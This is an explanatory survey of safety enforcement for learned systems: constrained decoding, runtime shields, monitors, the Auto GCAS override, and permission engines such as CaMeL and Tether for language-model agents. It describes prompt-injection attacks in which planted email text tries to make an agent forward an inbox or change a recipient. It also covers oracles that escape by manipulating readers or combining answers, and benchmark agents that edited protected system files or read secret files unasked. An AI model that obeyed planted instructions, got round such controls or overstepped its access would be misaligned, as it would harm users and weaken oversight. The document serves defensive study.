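Enforcing a programming language's grammar prevents only a few of the mistakes that stop a program from compiling. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) report that 94% of compilation errors in TypeScript programs written by open-weight models were type errors, which break the rules about which kinds of data can go where. For example, the function parseInt expects a string. If the variable num holds a number and the model has written "parseInt(num", closing the bracket would be a type error, but continuing with ".toString()" would not, because it turns the number into a string.

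The checker searches for a chain of operations that leads from the current type to the required type. Running this search on every possible next token would be too slow, so the software draws one token and checks only that one. If the token fails, the software sets its probability to zero and draws again. With the smallest model, the first draw was acceptable 99.4% of the time.

On two sets of programming problems, the method removed 75.3% and 52.1% of compilation errors, while perfect syntax alone would have removed only 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by a relative 3.5% when models wrote new code and by 37% when they repaired broken code. Generation took 39% to 52% longer.

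Some compilation errors remained because the model never finished. After a correction, it sometimes got stuck in a loop, adding valid operations until it ran out of time. The checker ensures that the model never stops at an invalid program (a safety property), but not that it eventually stops (a liveness property).

### What the restriction costs

Step-by-step masking can favour the wrong output. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is most likely to call something "great" or "huge", which the grammar forbids, and ends up writing "real disaster" instead of "major success". Suppose the grammar permits only these two phrases. The model gives "real" a probability of 2% and "major" 1%. After "real" it gives "disaster" only 1%, and after "major" it gives "success" 90%. The whole phrases then have probabilities of 0.02% and 0.9%, so "major success"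 should make up about 98% of the permitted outputs. But with step-by-step masking, the choice of first word depends only on the probabilities of "real" and "major", so the model writes "real" two times out of three, and "disaster" is then the only word permitted. Tuccio and colleagues reduce the problem by training the model under the grammar, which improved its scores by 9.8 points on average across three tasks.

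Even so, the mask in this example raises the probability of the right answer, "major success", from 0.9% to 33%. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking never lowers the probability of a right answer that the constraint permits, provided the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. Masking divides that probability by Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T, with one factor for each of the answer's T tokens, and no factor exceeds one. In the paper's experiments, masking matched or beat unconstrained generation under equal conditions, with gains of up to 17.4%.

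Much of the accuracy loss that people attribute to masking comes from the prompt. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that just asking six open-weight models for a structured format such as JSON lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points on average. The mask lowered it by another 1.6 points. Letting a model reason freely and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on a mathematics test when a grammar forced it to write XML.

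Constraints do the most harm when they exclude good answers. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, retested the type checker of Mündler and colleagues and found that it usually made programs worse. On one set of problems, the share of Qwen2.5-32B's programs that passed their tests fell from 82.3% to 72.3%. The two groups' results probably differ largely because Mündler and colleagues constrained only the programs that didn't compile without help, whereas Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program.

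That matters because the checker doesn't support all of TypeScript. A small model writing without constraints produced 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker rejected 982 of them. For instance, it rejects calls to functions that are defined later in the program. One model was about to call isPalindrome, which it would have defined further down. The checker blocked the name after "is", so the model wrote isNaN, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

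Biagiola and colleagues then used TOML, a configuration format simple enough for a grammar to cover in full. With the full grammar, the share of exactly correct documents rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for a small model and stayed at 62.5% for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters. When they forbade the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's share fell to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. Any document can be written without that space, so a restriction can seem harmless and still make a policy almost useless.

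### An oracle with a short list of answers

Some researchers have proposed restricting outputs as a safeguard against AI systems much more capable than people. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escaping its confinement above all else, and that at least one possible answer would let it escape, perhaps by manipulating the reader.

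A low-bandwidth oracle can answer only from a list L, which people have checked for answers that might lead to its escape. At its shortest, L contains only "yes" and "no". If people can estimate the length of the shortest message that could be dangerous, L might contain every message shorter than that. L could also be a list of companies, from which the oracle picks the one whose shares it predicts will do best next week. Its reward is then (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's actual rank, so the best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

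In addition to the list, Armstrong and O'Rourke require that the oracle maximize only the reward for its current answer, because otherwise it might plan a series of answers that are individually harmless but together lead to its release. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If investors buy shares in whichever company the oracle names, it can earn its reward by naming one whose share price will rise because of the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer remains the best after people hear it.

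*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats an older objection that isolating an oracle offers little safety if its aims conflict with those of its users. Restricting the oracle to a short list of outputs partly answers this objection, since it limits the oracle's possible answers whatever its aims. But the list cannot ensure that the oracle pursues only its current reward, because that depends on how training turned out.

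### Harm from permitted outputs

Whether an output is harmful usually depends on the situation. A speed of 2 m/s is fine when the wall is 10 m away but causes a crash when it is 1 m away. Because the cart measures this distance, a mask can block that speed only when the wall is too close. Deciding when to block the answer "yes" to "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" is much harder, because the checker would need information about the mushroom.

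*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes studying this problem with a chess player whose adviser may secretly want the player to lose and can pursue that goal by suggesting only legal moves. Hostile advisers would be common enough that a player would do worse by always following the advice than by always ignoring it.

Structured data can also have the right form and the wrong content, a failure that *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema" in small models. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. For three models, having the provider enforce the format changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and between 4% and 19% of the outputs still failed the JSON check. A proof about a decoding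 algorithm therefore does not automatically cover a commercial service that offers the same feature.

Permitted outputs can also combine into something that nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, when people are confident only that messages of up to 5 bits are safe. If they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, each oracle chooses from 32 checked messages, but together they can produce any of 1,024 pairs, some of which may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can verify and reward the first answer before they ask for the second. In a longer exchange, an oracle could use 1,561 yes-or-no answers to spell out any of the 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. An ordinary language model already works like this, since it picks every token from a fixed list and hardly any token is harmful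 by itself.

ACAS Xu has the same problem, since checking each piece of advice separately doesn't show where a series of turns will lead. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined whole encounters by rounding the positions and movements of the aircraft and searching backwards from the unsafe states, and found that the neural network version of the early prototype was unsafe.

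A sequence of outputs is safe if every permitted output preserves the conditions that make the next one safe. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), a learned policy keeps a quadcopter hovering by choosing from a finite set of control settings. Each setting provably keeps the quadcopter inside a safe region if it starts there, so no sequence of choices can lead out of the region. Constrained decoding works for the same reason, because every permitted token leaves a text that can still become grammatical. Extending this to harmful advice would require defining the set of conversations that can always continue without harm, which is at least as hard as defining harm.

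## Runtime shields for control policies

For the cart, the stopping distance determines which actions to mask, but in many machines an action can lead to a safety violation much later. A shield checks each action a policy proposes at run time and blocks or replaces it if it could lead to a violation. A program can compute the shield's rule from a model of the environment and a safety property, without analyzing the network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach for learned policies.

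### A game against the environment

A shield has to keep the system out of every state from which a collision is unavoidable. For example, a cart moving at 2 m/s half a metre from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the collision. To rule out such states, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the safety property as a game. In each turn, the environment makes any move that the model allows, and the system then chooses an action. The system loses if the trajectory ever breaks the safety rule. A system that can win against the worst allowed moves is also safe against the less hostile ones that real environments usually make.

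The construction goes like this:

1. Build a finite model of the environment that allows everything the real one can do. It needs to include only what matters for the safety property.
2. Combine the model with the property, so that each state of the game also records anything the rule depends on, such as how long a valve has been open.
3. Let W₀ be the set of all states that don't break the rule. Remove every state in which the environment has a move that the system cannot answer without leaving the set.
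4. Repeat until a round removes nothing. The states that remain are the winning region W.
5. In each state, allow exactly those actions that keep the system in W.

Step 3 in symbols, with l for the environment's move, a for the action and δ(s, l, a) for the next state, is

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : for every l there is an a with δ(s, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ}

For the cart, W₀ contains every combination of speed and gap with a gap above zero. Full braking is always the safest action. Braking from its top speed of 2 m/s, the cart travels 0.195 m in 0.1 s and slows to 1.9 m/s, so the first round removes every state with a speed of 2 m/s and a gap of 0.195 m or less. The cart covers another 0.185 m before the next decision, so the second round raises the gap limit at top speed to 0.38 m. Each round adds 0.01 m less than the one before. The twentieth adds 0.005 m and brings the limit to exactly 2 m. The next round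 removes nothing, because the cart has stopped after 20 braking steps.

The shield permits 2 m/s only if the cart will still be in the winning region at the next decision. This gives the familiar limit of 2.2 m, which is 0.2 m of travel plus 2 m of braking. For any speed u at or above the current speed, the gap must exceed 0.1u + u²/2, which is 0.6 m for 1 m/s. The shield is therefore more permissive than the braking rule in the cart's earlier proof. Under that rule, a cart standing 2.1 m from the wall can never move closer, while the shield lets it set off at up to 1.95 m/s.

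A coarser model removes some of this freedom. Suppose the program stores gaps in whole centimetres and assumes the worst position within each centimetre. The twenty braking steps then count as 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 1 cm, which adds up to 2.1 m, and the shield requires about 2.3 m for top speed instead of 2.2 m.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is correct. Every state in W has at least one action that keeps the system in W, so a shielded system that starts there never leaves, as long as the environment does only what the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, the model allows some environment in which that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

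Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to one litre a second flows out, and between one and two litres a second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add six litres. Within these limits, a learning algorithm can learn which water levels save the most energy, which nobody knows in advance.

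A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, which amounts to an action mask. It can also wait until the policy has chosen and replace only unsafe actions, which works even for a finished policy that was designed without a shield. During training, the algorithm may penalize the policy for proposing actions that the shield rejects, or may give it the reward earned by the replacement action. Neither method ensures that the final policy stops proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

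### Barrier functions and backup controllers

Cars and aircraft move continuously, and a finite model of them can be too coarse to be useful or too large to solve. Control engineers often describe the safe states with a control barrier function h instead, which is at least zero in the safe states and negative elsewhere. Suppose that the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input. The condition is that in every safe state some available input u satisfies

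∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α on the right is increasing, with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is α(h) = γh for some positive constant γ. So h is allowed to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, but only slowly near the edge, and not at all on the edge. With this choice of α, h after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−γt), so if it starts above zero it stays above zero. At run time, a filter considers the inputs that satisfy the condition and picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. The condition is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

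For the cart, let the input be the acceleration a, which is −1 m/s² under full braking, and let h = d − v²/2, the gap minus the stopping distance. Then h changes at the rate −v(1 + a), and for a moving cart the condition becomes

a ≤ γ(d − v²/2)/v − 1

Full braking always satisfies this in a safe state. If γ is 1 per second, a cart at top speed has to start slowing down at 4 m, and at 3 m it must brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder. If γ is 10 per second, it can keep its top speed until the gap is 2.2 m. The shield has the same limit, because 1/γ then equals the 0.1 s between decisions. The formula assumes the input can change at any instant, so a controller that decides at intervals generally needs a small extra margin.

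Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The gap alone won't work, because it shrinks at the rate v regardless of the current acceleration. The filter would therefore demand an immediate drop in speed, which no brake can deliver.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed a simpler arrangement, the Simplex design, in the 1990s. A sophisticated but unverified controller normally runs the machine. A second, much simpler controller has been proven to keep the machine safe if it starts from any state in a certain region. Just before the machine could leave that region, a switch hands control to the simple controller. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) traces shielding back to this design.

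The backup controller determines how much freedom the main one has. If the cart is at top speed and its backup brakes fully, the switch acts with 2.2 m left. A gentler backup that protects fragile cargo by braking at only 0.5 m/s² needs 4 m to stop, so the switch must act with 4.2 m left. A shield computed from the game accounts for every possible way of staying safe, so for the same model it is never more restrictive than Simplex. However, computing it requires solving the game, while Simplex only requires verifying one simple controller and the switch.

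### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any run-time check. In 2000 Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can do nothing except halt it. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, by an argument along these lines:

- Suppose that a trajectory breaks the rule. The monitor must halt it at some point, when it has seen only a finite part.
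- The monitor would also halt every other trajectory that begins in the same way.
- It must not halt an acceptable trajectory, so none of the trajectories that begin in this way is acceptable.
- A finite part of the trajectory is therefore enough to show the violation, which is what defines a safety property.

A monitor that halts programs can't enforce every safety property. For example, "reach the bay within 60 seconds" is a safety property, but halting a cart's software at 59 seconds does not get the cart to the bay. Halting the software does not stop a moving cart either, so a shield for a machine needs a model of the environment to know how early to act. A monitor for ordinary software can often manage without such a model, because a program does nothing after it halts.

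Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later analysed monitors that can also suppress and insert actions, which they called edit automata. These can enforce some liveness properties. Suppose a hospital cart has a drug drawer, and every opening must eventually be followed by a log entry. No finite trajectory is enough to violate this rule, because the entry could still come, so a monitor that can only halt the software can't enforce it. An edit automaton can hold back the command to open the drawer until the policy issues the command to log it, and then release both. In general, buffering actions like this can enforce any rule under which an endless trajectory is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are.

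A shield can hold back actions involving drawers, payments and messages, but it can't delay a brake command. A shield for a moving machine has to produce an action at every step, so it can rarely use the extra power that comes from holding actions back. It can still keep a goal reachable. The shields of Georgescu and colleagues block any action after which the environment could prevent the system from ever reaching its goals. The policy may still put off those goals forever, because the shield doesn't make it pursue them.

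### Shields for risks that nobody can remove

If the cart's brakes fail completely once in a million uses, every state in which the cart is moving can end in a collision. Solving the game therefore removes all these states, and the shield keeps the cart parked. A useful rule for such a machine must tolerate a small probability of failure. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action.

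Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tool that builds shields from such models. For each action, the tool calculates the probability of an eventual violation if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′)

The sum covers all possible next states s′. P is the probability of reaching each one, and m is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from there. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a threshold such as 5%. If a state has no such action, the shield allows the least risky ones.

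Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose that the cart can save time by cutting a blind corner, with a 1% chance of a collision each time. Each shortcut passes the 5% test, because the calculation assumes that the cart will be careful afterwards, but a cart that takes the shortcut 100 times has a 63% chance of a collision. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that δ-shields, a common family of shields with local thresholds, guarantee no bound on the overall risk.

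If the permitted probability of disaster is zero, a shield can make every policy safe and leave every safe policy alone. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are provably models in which no shield can do both. One such model has five states and a limit of 50%. A machine goes left or right with equal probability, and on each side it can choose a safe action or a reckless one that always ends in disaster. A policy that is reckless on only one side is acceptable, but one that is reckless on both is not.

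In any single run, the shield's observations cover only one side. If the machine has gone left and the policy selects the reckless action, what it would have done on the right cannot be determined. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with an acceptable policy, but a shield that allows the action on both sides makes disaster certain for a policy that is reckless on both.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that are safe and can't become more permissive without becoming unsafe. In the example, such a shield might allow recklessness on the left but never on the right. They start with a strict shield and add choices from a record of the policy's behaviour, keeping each addition only if the shield as a whole remains safe. They tested this on simulated tasks, including the drone delivery task in the table, where the permitted probability of failure is 20% and the policy ignores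 safety.

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical, no risk allowed | 0% | 20.7% |
| Threshold on each action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from recorded behaviour | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built while the policy runs | 16.0% | 53.8% |

In a battery-management task, the shield with a threshold on each action did even worse. It let every action through, and the policy failed 47.9% of the time, against a limit of 1%. The new shields stayed within the limit but allowed only slightly more actions than a classical shield, about 79% compared with 77%. Even the slowest new shield could check about 700 actions a second, far more than the ten a second that the cart takes.

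A shield built while the policy runs must wait until a run ends before it changes. Suppose the shield in the example started by allowing no recklessness and updated itself immediately. It would then allow the left-hand risk in any run that went left and the right-hand risk in any run that went right. Each updated shield would be safe, but a policy that is reckless on both sides would never be blocked.

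### Probabilities learned from samples

The impossibility result assumes that the shield has access only to the policy's actions. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by requiring the policy to allocate its risk in advance. The policy starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of violation. With each action, it assigns a new budget to every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the average of the new budgets, weighted by probability, is no higher than the current budget. Each state's budget must be at least the smallest risk achievable there. In the left-or-right example, the policy starts with 0.5 and can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse. It must assign these budgets before the direction is determined, so it can't be reckless on both sides.

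Their shields also work when the exact probabilities are unknown. A robust Markov decision process gives a set of possible values for each probability, for example that a wheel slips between 0% and 1% of the time, and the shield uses the worst values in the set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, which means that every policy it accepts keeps the probability of violation within the limit for all values in the set. They also prove that it is optimal, which means that for every safe policy, the shield accepts some policy that earns at least as much reward. Optimality requires calculating the smallest achievable risks exactly. With approximate values the shield is still sound, but the best accepted policy may earn a little less. Optimality can also fail if the shield's simplified model treats different situations as the same.

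The sets can come from data. If the cart brakes 1,000 times and never slips, the standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of slipping runs from 0 to 0.37%. A model has many such probabilities, and the guarantee fails if even one of them lies outside its interval, so the intervals have to be wider. If the model has 1,000 probabilities, 95% confidence in all of them together requires raising the upper end of the slipping interval to 1.05%.

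With at least 95% confidence, every policy that the shield accepts keeps the probability of violation within the limit. There is at most a 5% chance that the samples were misleading, in which case the shield might allow a higher risk in every run. Even a large sample cannot show that an event is impossible, so the method has to assume either that engineers know which transitions can happen or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability.

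Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested these shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Whenever they could construct a shield, the policies stayed within the limit. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit. As the samples grew, the policies earned rewards closer to those earned with a shield built from the true probabilities. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often exceeded the limit with small and medium samples. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, which is too few to confirm a low violation rate, so the assurance comes mainly from the proof.

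All the samples came from simulators, where a program can try every action in every state any number of times. Collecting the same data with a real cart would require repeatedly driving it at the wall.

### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee ends when the environment does something that the model rules out. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, such an event counts as a win for the system, because the system only has to be safe in environments that fit the model. The shield may then allow any action.

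Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this with a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and must stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

Their system tries to repair the shield while the machine is in use. A checker compares events with the assumptions and pauses the policy when an assumption fails. A learning program then weakens the assumptions until they fit the observed events, and a second program tests whether a shield can still enforce all the rules. If not, the learning program weakens the rules as well. For the mine, the learning program changed the first rule so that the pump has to run at high water only if there is no methane. The researchers also wanted high water to clear eventually.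 No shield can keep that possible if methane might stay forever, so they had to assume that gas-free periods long enough for pumping keep returning.

In simulations where high water and methane did occur together, policies with the repaired shield obeyed the rules in every evaluation, while policies with the original shield never did. A fixed controller derived from the repaired rules was just as safe but earned much less reward. Two methods that train a policy to respect constraints without a shield succeeded during training, but only about 1% of the time once the assumption failed. In another test, on the Atari game Seaquest, the submarine suddenly began to use oxygen twice as fast as assumed in the model. The original shield almost always failed. The repaired one never let the oxygen run out, but it gave up some of the goals of reaching divers.

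The perfect scores are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers measured success against the repaired rules, which are weaker than the original ones. The method also can respond only after it observes a broken assumption, and it then needs time to compute a new shield. That delay is acceptable in a game that can pause, or in a mine where high water and methane together do no immediate harm. But the method would detect the cart's weak brakes only when the cart used them, perhaps 2.2 m from the wall, with no time to compute a new shield.

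Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use two run-time checks, both derived with proof from a verified model of the machine. The first checks that the proof covers the policy's action, and the second checks that the machine has moved as the model predicts. After 0.1 s of full braking from 2 m/s, for example, the cart's speed should be 1.9 m/s. If it is 1.92 m/s, the brakes are delivering only 0.8 m/s², and the second check fails after a single decision. As long as both checks succeed, the safety proof for the model applies to the learned policy, both during and after training.

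If the motion doesn't fit the model, Fulton and Platzer let the policy choose any action. They reason that the proof no longer applies, so the verified actions may not be the safest. They also reward the policy for returning to states where the model is accurate, which reduced the number of unsafe states in preliminary experiments. Allowing any action seems unwise for the cart, because full braking is still its best option when the brakes are weak. Designers can avoid the problem by assuming weaker brakes from the start or by testing the brakes far from the wall, but they have to anticipate the failure.

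### An override in service

Fighter aircraft carry an automatic override that resembles the Simplex design, with a human pilot in place of the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the prediction uses the aircraft's navigation data, its performance and a stored terrain map. If the system predicts a crash, it takes over at the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In one case, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system began the recovery before he came round.

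The system waits until the last moment to intervene because pilots often fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command responsible for fighters, says the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". This is the practical equivalent of a shield that interferes as little as possible.

The system entered service on US F-16s in late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin had published the same figures several years earlier, so the true total may be higher. Israel's F-16s are about to get the system, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will install it on two aircraft types.

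Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the collision avoidance system can prevent 98% of these deaths. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

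This is good evidence that a simple override can prevent a crash even when the controller has failed completely, as when a pilot is unconscious. It is weaker evidence about how often such an override fails. The count of saves comes from the manufacturer, and a failure rate would also require the number of crashes that the system did not prevent. The override depends on its map and sensors, and pilots can switch it off in flight. Pilots also rarely fly at the ground on purpose, but a learned policy trained for speed could learn to go right up to the limit on every run, so its safety would depend on the override each time.

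## Enforced rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act through tools such as an email account or a command line. The model writes a request that names a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This software is a convenient place for a shield, because an engine outside the model can check each request against written rules and a record of past actions before the tool runs. Constrained decoding can ensure that a request has the right format, but whether the agent may email a file depends on the file's contents and who will receive it. Security engineers call the written rules a policy, or a permission policy to distinguish them from a learned policy such as the model itself.

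The main threat is prompt injection. An agent that summarises someone's email also reads messages from strangers, and one of these may contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the model receives the user's request and the stranger's text as one sequence of tokens, and that nobody knows a reliable way to make it follow only the user's instructions. He considers a detector that catches 99% of attacks inadequate, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

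A rule enforced outside the model applies no matter what text the model follows. Unlike a brake command, an email can also be delayed while the engine checks it against the rules.

### A private file and an outside address

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) explains the engine of the same name with an example in which data from a private file may not go to an outside address. The file, servers.csv, is a company's list of its servers. The agent also uploads harmless status reports to an outside website.

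Each file f has a label σ(f), which here is either Public or the higher label Sensitive. The agent's context, meaning the text that the model has read so far, has a label T. Together these labels are the engine's state. At the start, servers.csv is Sensitive and everything else is Public. The rule, slightly simplified, is

allow upload(f) to an outside address only if T ⊔ σ(f) = Public

where ⊔ selects the higher of two labels. Four requests then go like this:

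| Request | Decision | Change of state |
|---|---|---|
| Upload report.txt | Allow: T and the file are both Public | None |
| Copy servers.csv over report.txt | Allow: nothing leaves the machine | report.txt becomes Sensitive |
| Upload report.txt | Refuse: the file is Sensitive | None |
| Upload status.txt | Allow: T and the file are both Public | None |

The first and third requests are identical, so an engine that considered each request in isolation would have to treat them alike. Labels solve this by storing the relevant part of the past. A short argument, much like the one for the cart, shows that they do so reliably:

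- At the start, only servers.csv contains its data, and its label is Sensitive.
- A copy gets at least the label of the original.
- When the model reads a file, T rises to at least that file's label. Any file that the model writes afterwards gets at least the label T.

After any number of steps, everything that contains data from servers.csv is therefore Sensitive, and the rule keeps it inside.

Copying the file left T unchanged because its contents never reached the model. If the agent displays servers.csv, T becomes Sensitive, and the engine will block every later upload to an outside address, including uploads of status.txt. This can block harmless uploads, but the model could have put the private data into anything it wrote after reading the file. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody can yet track which inputs influenced which part of a language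 model's output, so the output has to take on the labels of all the inputs.

Labels can also express trust. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a permission policy sets a maximum label for the context and for each argument of a call, and the engine allows the call only if no label exceeds its maximum. If Untrusted ranks above Trusted, setting the maximum for a payment's recipient to Trusted stops a web page from choosing the recipient. In Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, a label is a set of permitted readers. If an agent bases a reply on an email that Alex and Marco both received, the reply has the label {Alex, Marco}, and the agent can send it to Marco without asking anyone.

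Some rules concern the order of actions, such as requiring an identity check before a refund. *APPA* (2026) therefore combines labels with a log of past events that the system can add to but not edit.

### Planning before reading

An agent is less useful once untrusted text has entered its context, so one remedy is to have the model plan before it reads. Willison proposed this in 2023, with two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds labels to this design. Willison gives the example of a user who asks the agent to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of a meeting the next day:

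1. The privileged model, which has seen only this request, writes a short program. It fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address comes from an email, so it is untrusted.
3. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks the rule for sending email. If the user's policy lists the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

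Willison's original design lacked the tags, so it could not stop a hostile email from supplying a different address.

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, but holds even if everything the tools return is hostile. Tool output can't add steps to the program because the privileged model never sees it, and any value derived from it is checked against the rules. This argument rests on CaMeL's design, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that the system has not been formally verified. They recommend modelling the interpreter in a proof assistant and proving noninterference, which means that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs except through approved channels.

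CaMeL considerably reduces the number of tasks an agent completes and increases the computation it needs. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks with planted instructions. Later comparisons found much lower rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, against 59 for the paper's own system. *AgentSys* (2026) also measured a completion rate of about 30%, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens in that test, compared with 0.82 million for an undefended agent. With the larger GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took about 2.8 times as many input tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. All three papers promote rival defences, and the completion rate probably depends a good deal on how well the privileged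 model writes programs. That model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL agents became reasonably useful. Separate calls to the quarantined model also take time, and Tallam and Miller estimate that going through ten emails would take more than ten seconds at the speed of GPT-4.

AgentDojo has become a weak test of security. Every model tested in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks without any enforcement, so a perfect score is little evidence that an enforcement engine works. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its rules still apply when a model follows a planted instruction.

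### Rules for arbitrary commands

CaMeL needs to know what each tool does. A coding agent often types commands into a shell, where a single command can start a script that reads, writes and sends almost anything. Tether, which comes mainly from Google DeepMind, finds out what a command does by running it provisionally:

1. The command runs in a disposable layer on top of the real file system, and a proxy holds its outgoing network requests.
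2. A tracer records the system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system.
3. Software translates these into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. If a program reads one file and later writes another, this counts as a copy even if the contents are unrelated. The translation is meant to be an over-approximation.
4. A monitor written in Lean checks the abstract actions against the permission policy. If it allows them, the file changes become permanent and the network requests go out. Otherwise the system discards both.

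Sistla and colleagues proved two kinds of theorem in Lean. The first kind is about the rule language itself. For example, adding a permissive rule can never override a refusal, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. The second kind covers seven properties of the 24-rule policy in their experiments, which hold for sequences of abstract actions of any length. Two of these properties are that Secret data never enters a context that starts without it, and that an agent that has seen Sensitive or Untrusted data cannot gain administrator privileges.

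The threat model assumes a stronger attacker than CaMeL's does. The attacker may choose every command and know every rule, but can't alter the monitor or break out of the sandbox. The theorems cover only the monitor and its policy, so security also depends on the tracer, the translation, the proxy and the operating system working correctly.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected system file without being asked to. In another 17, the agent had read secret files, typically through a search that opened every file on the machine. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the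 attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. Given Tether's rules, it stopped only 3.5% of the harmless runs but missed about one attack in nine.

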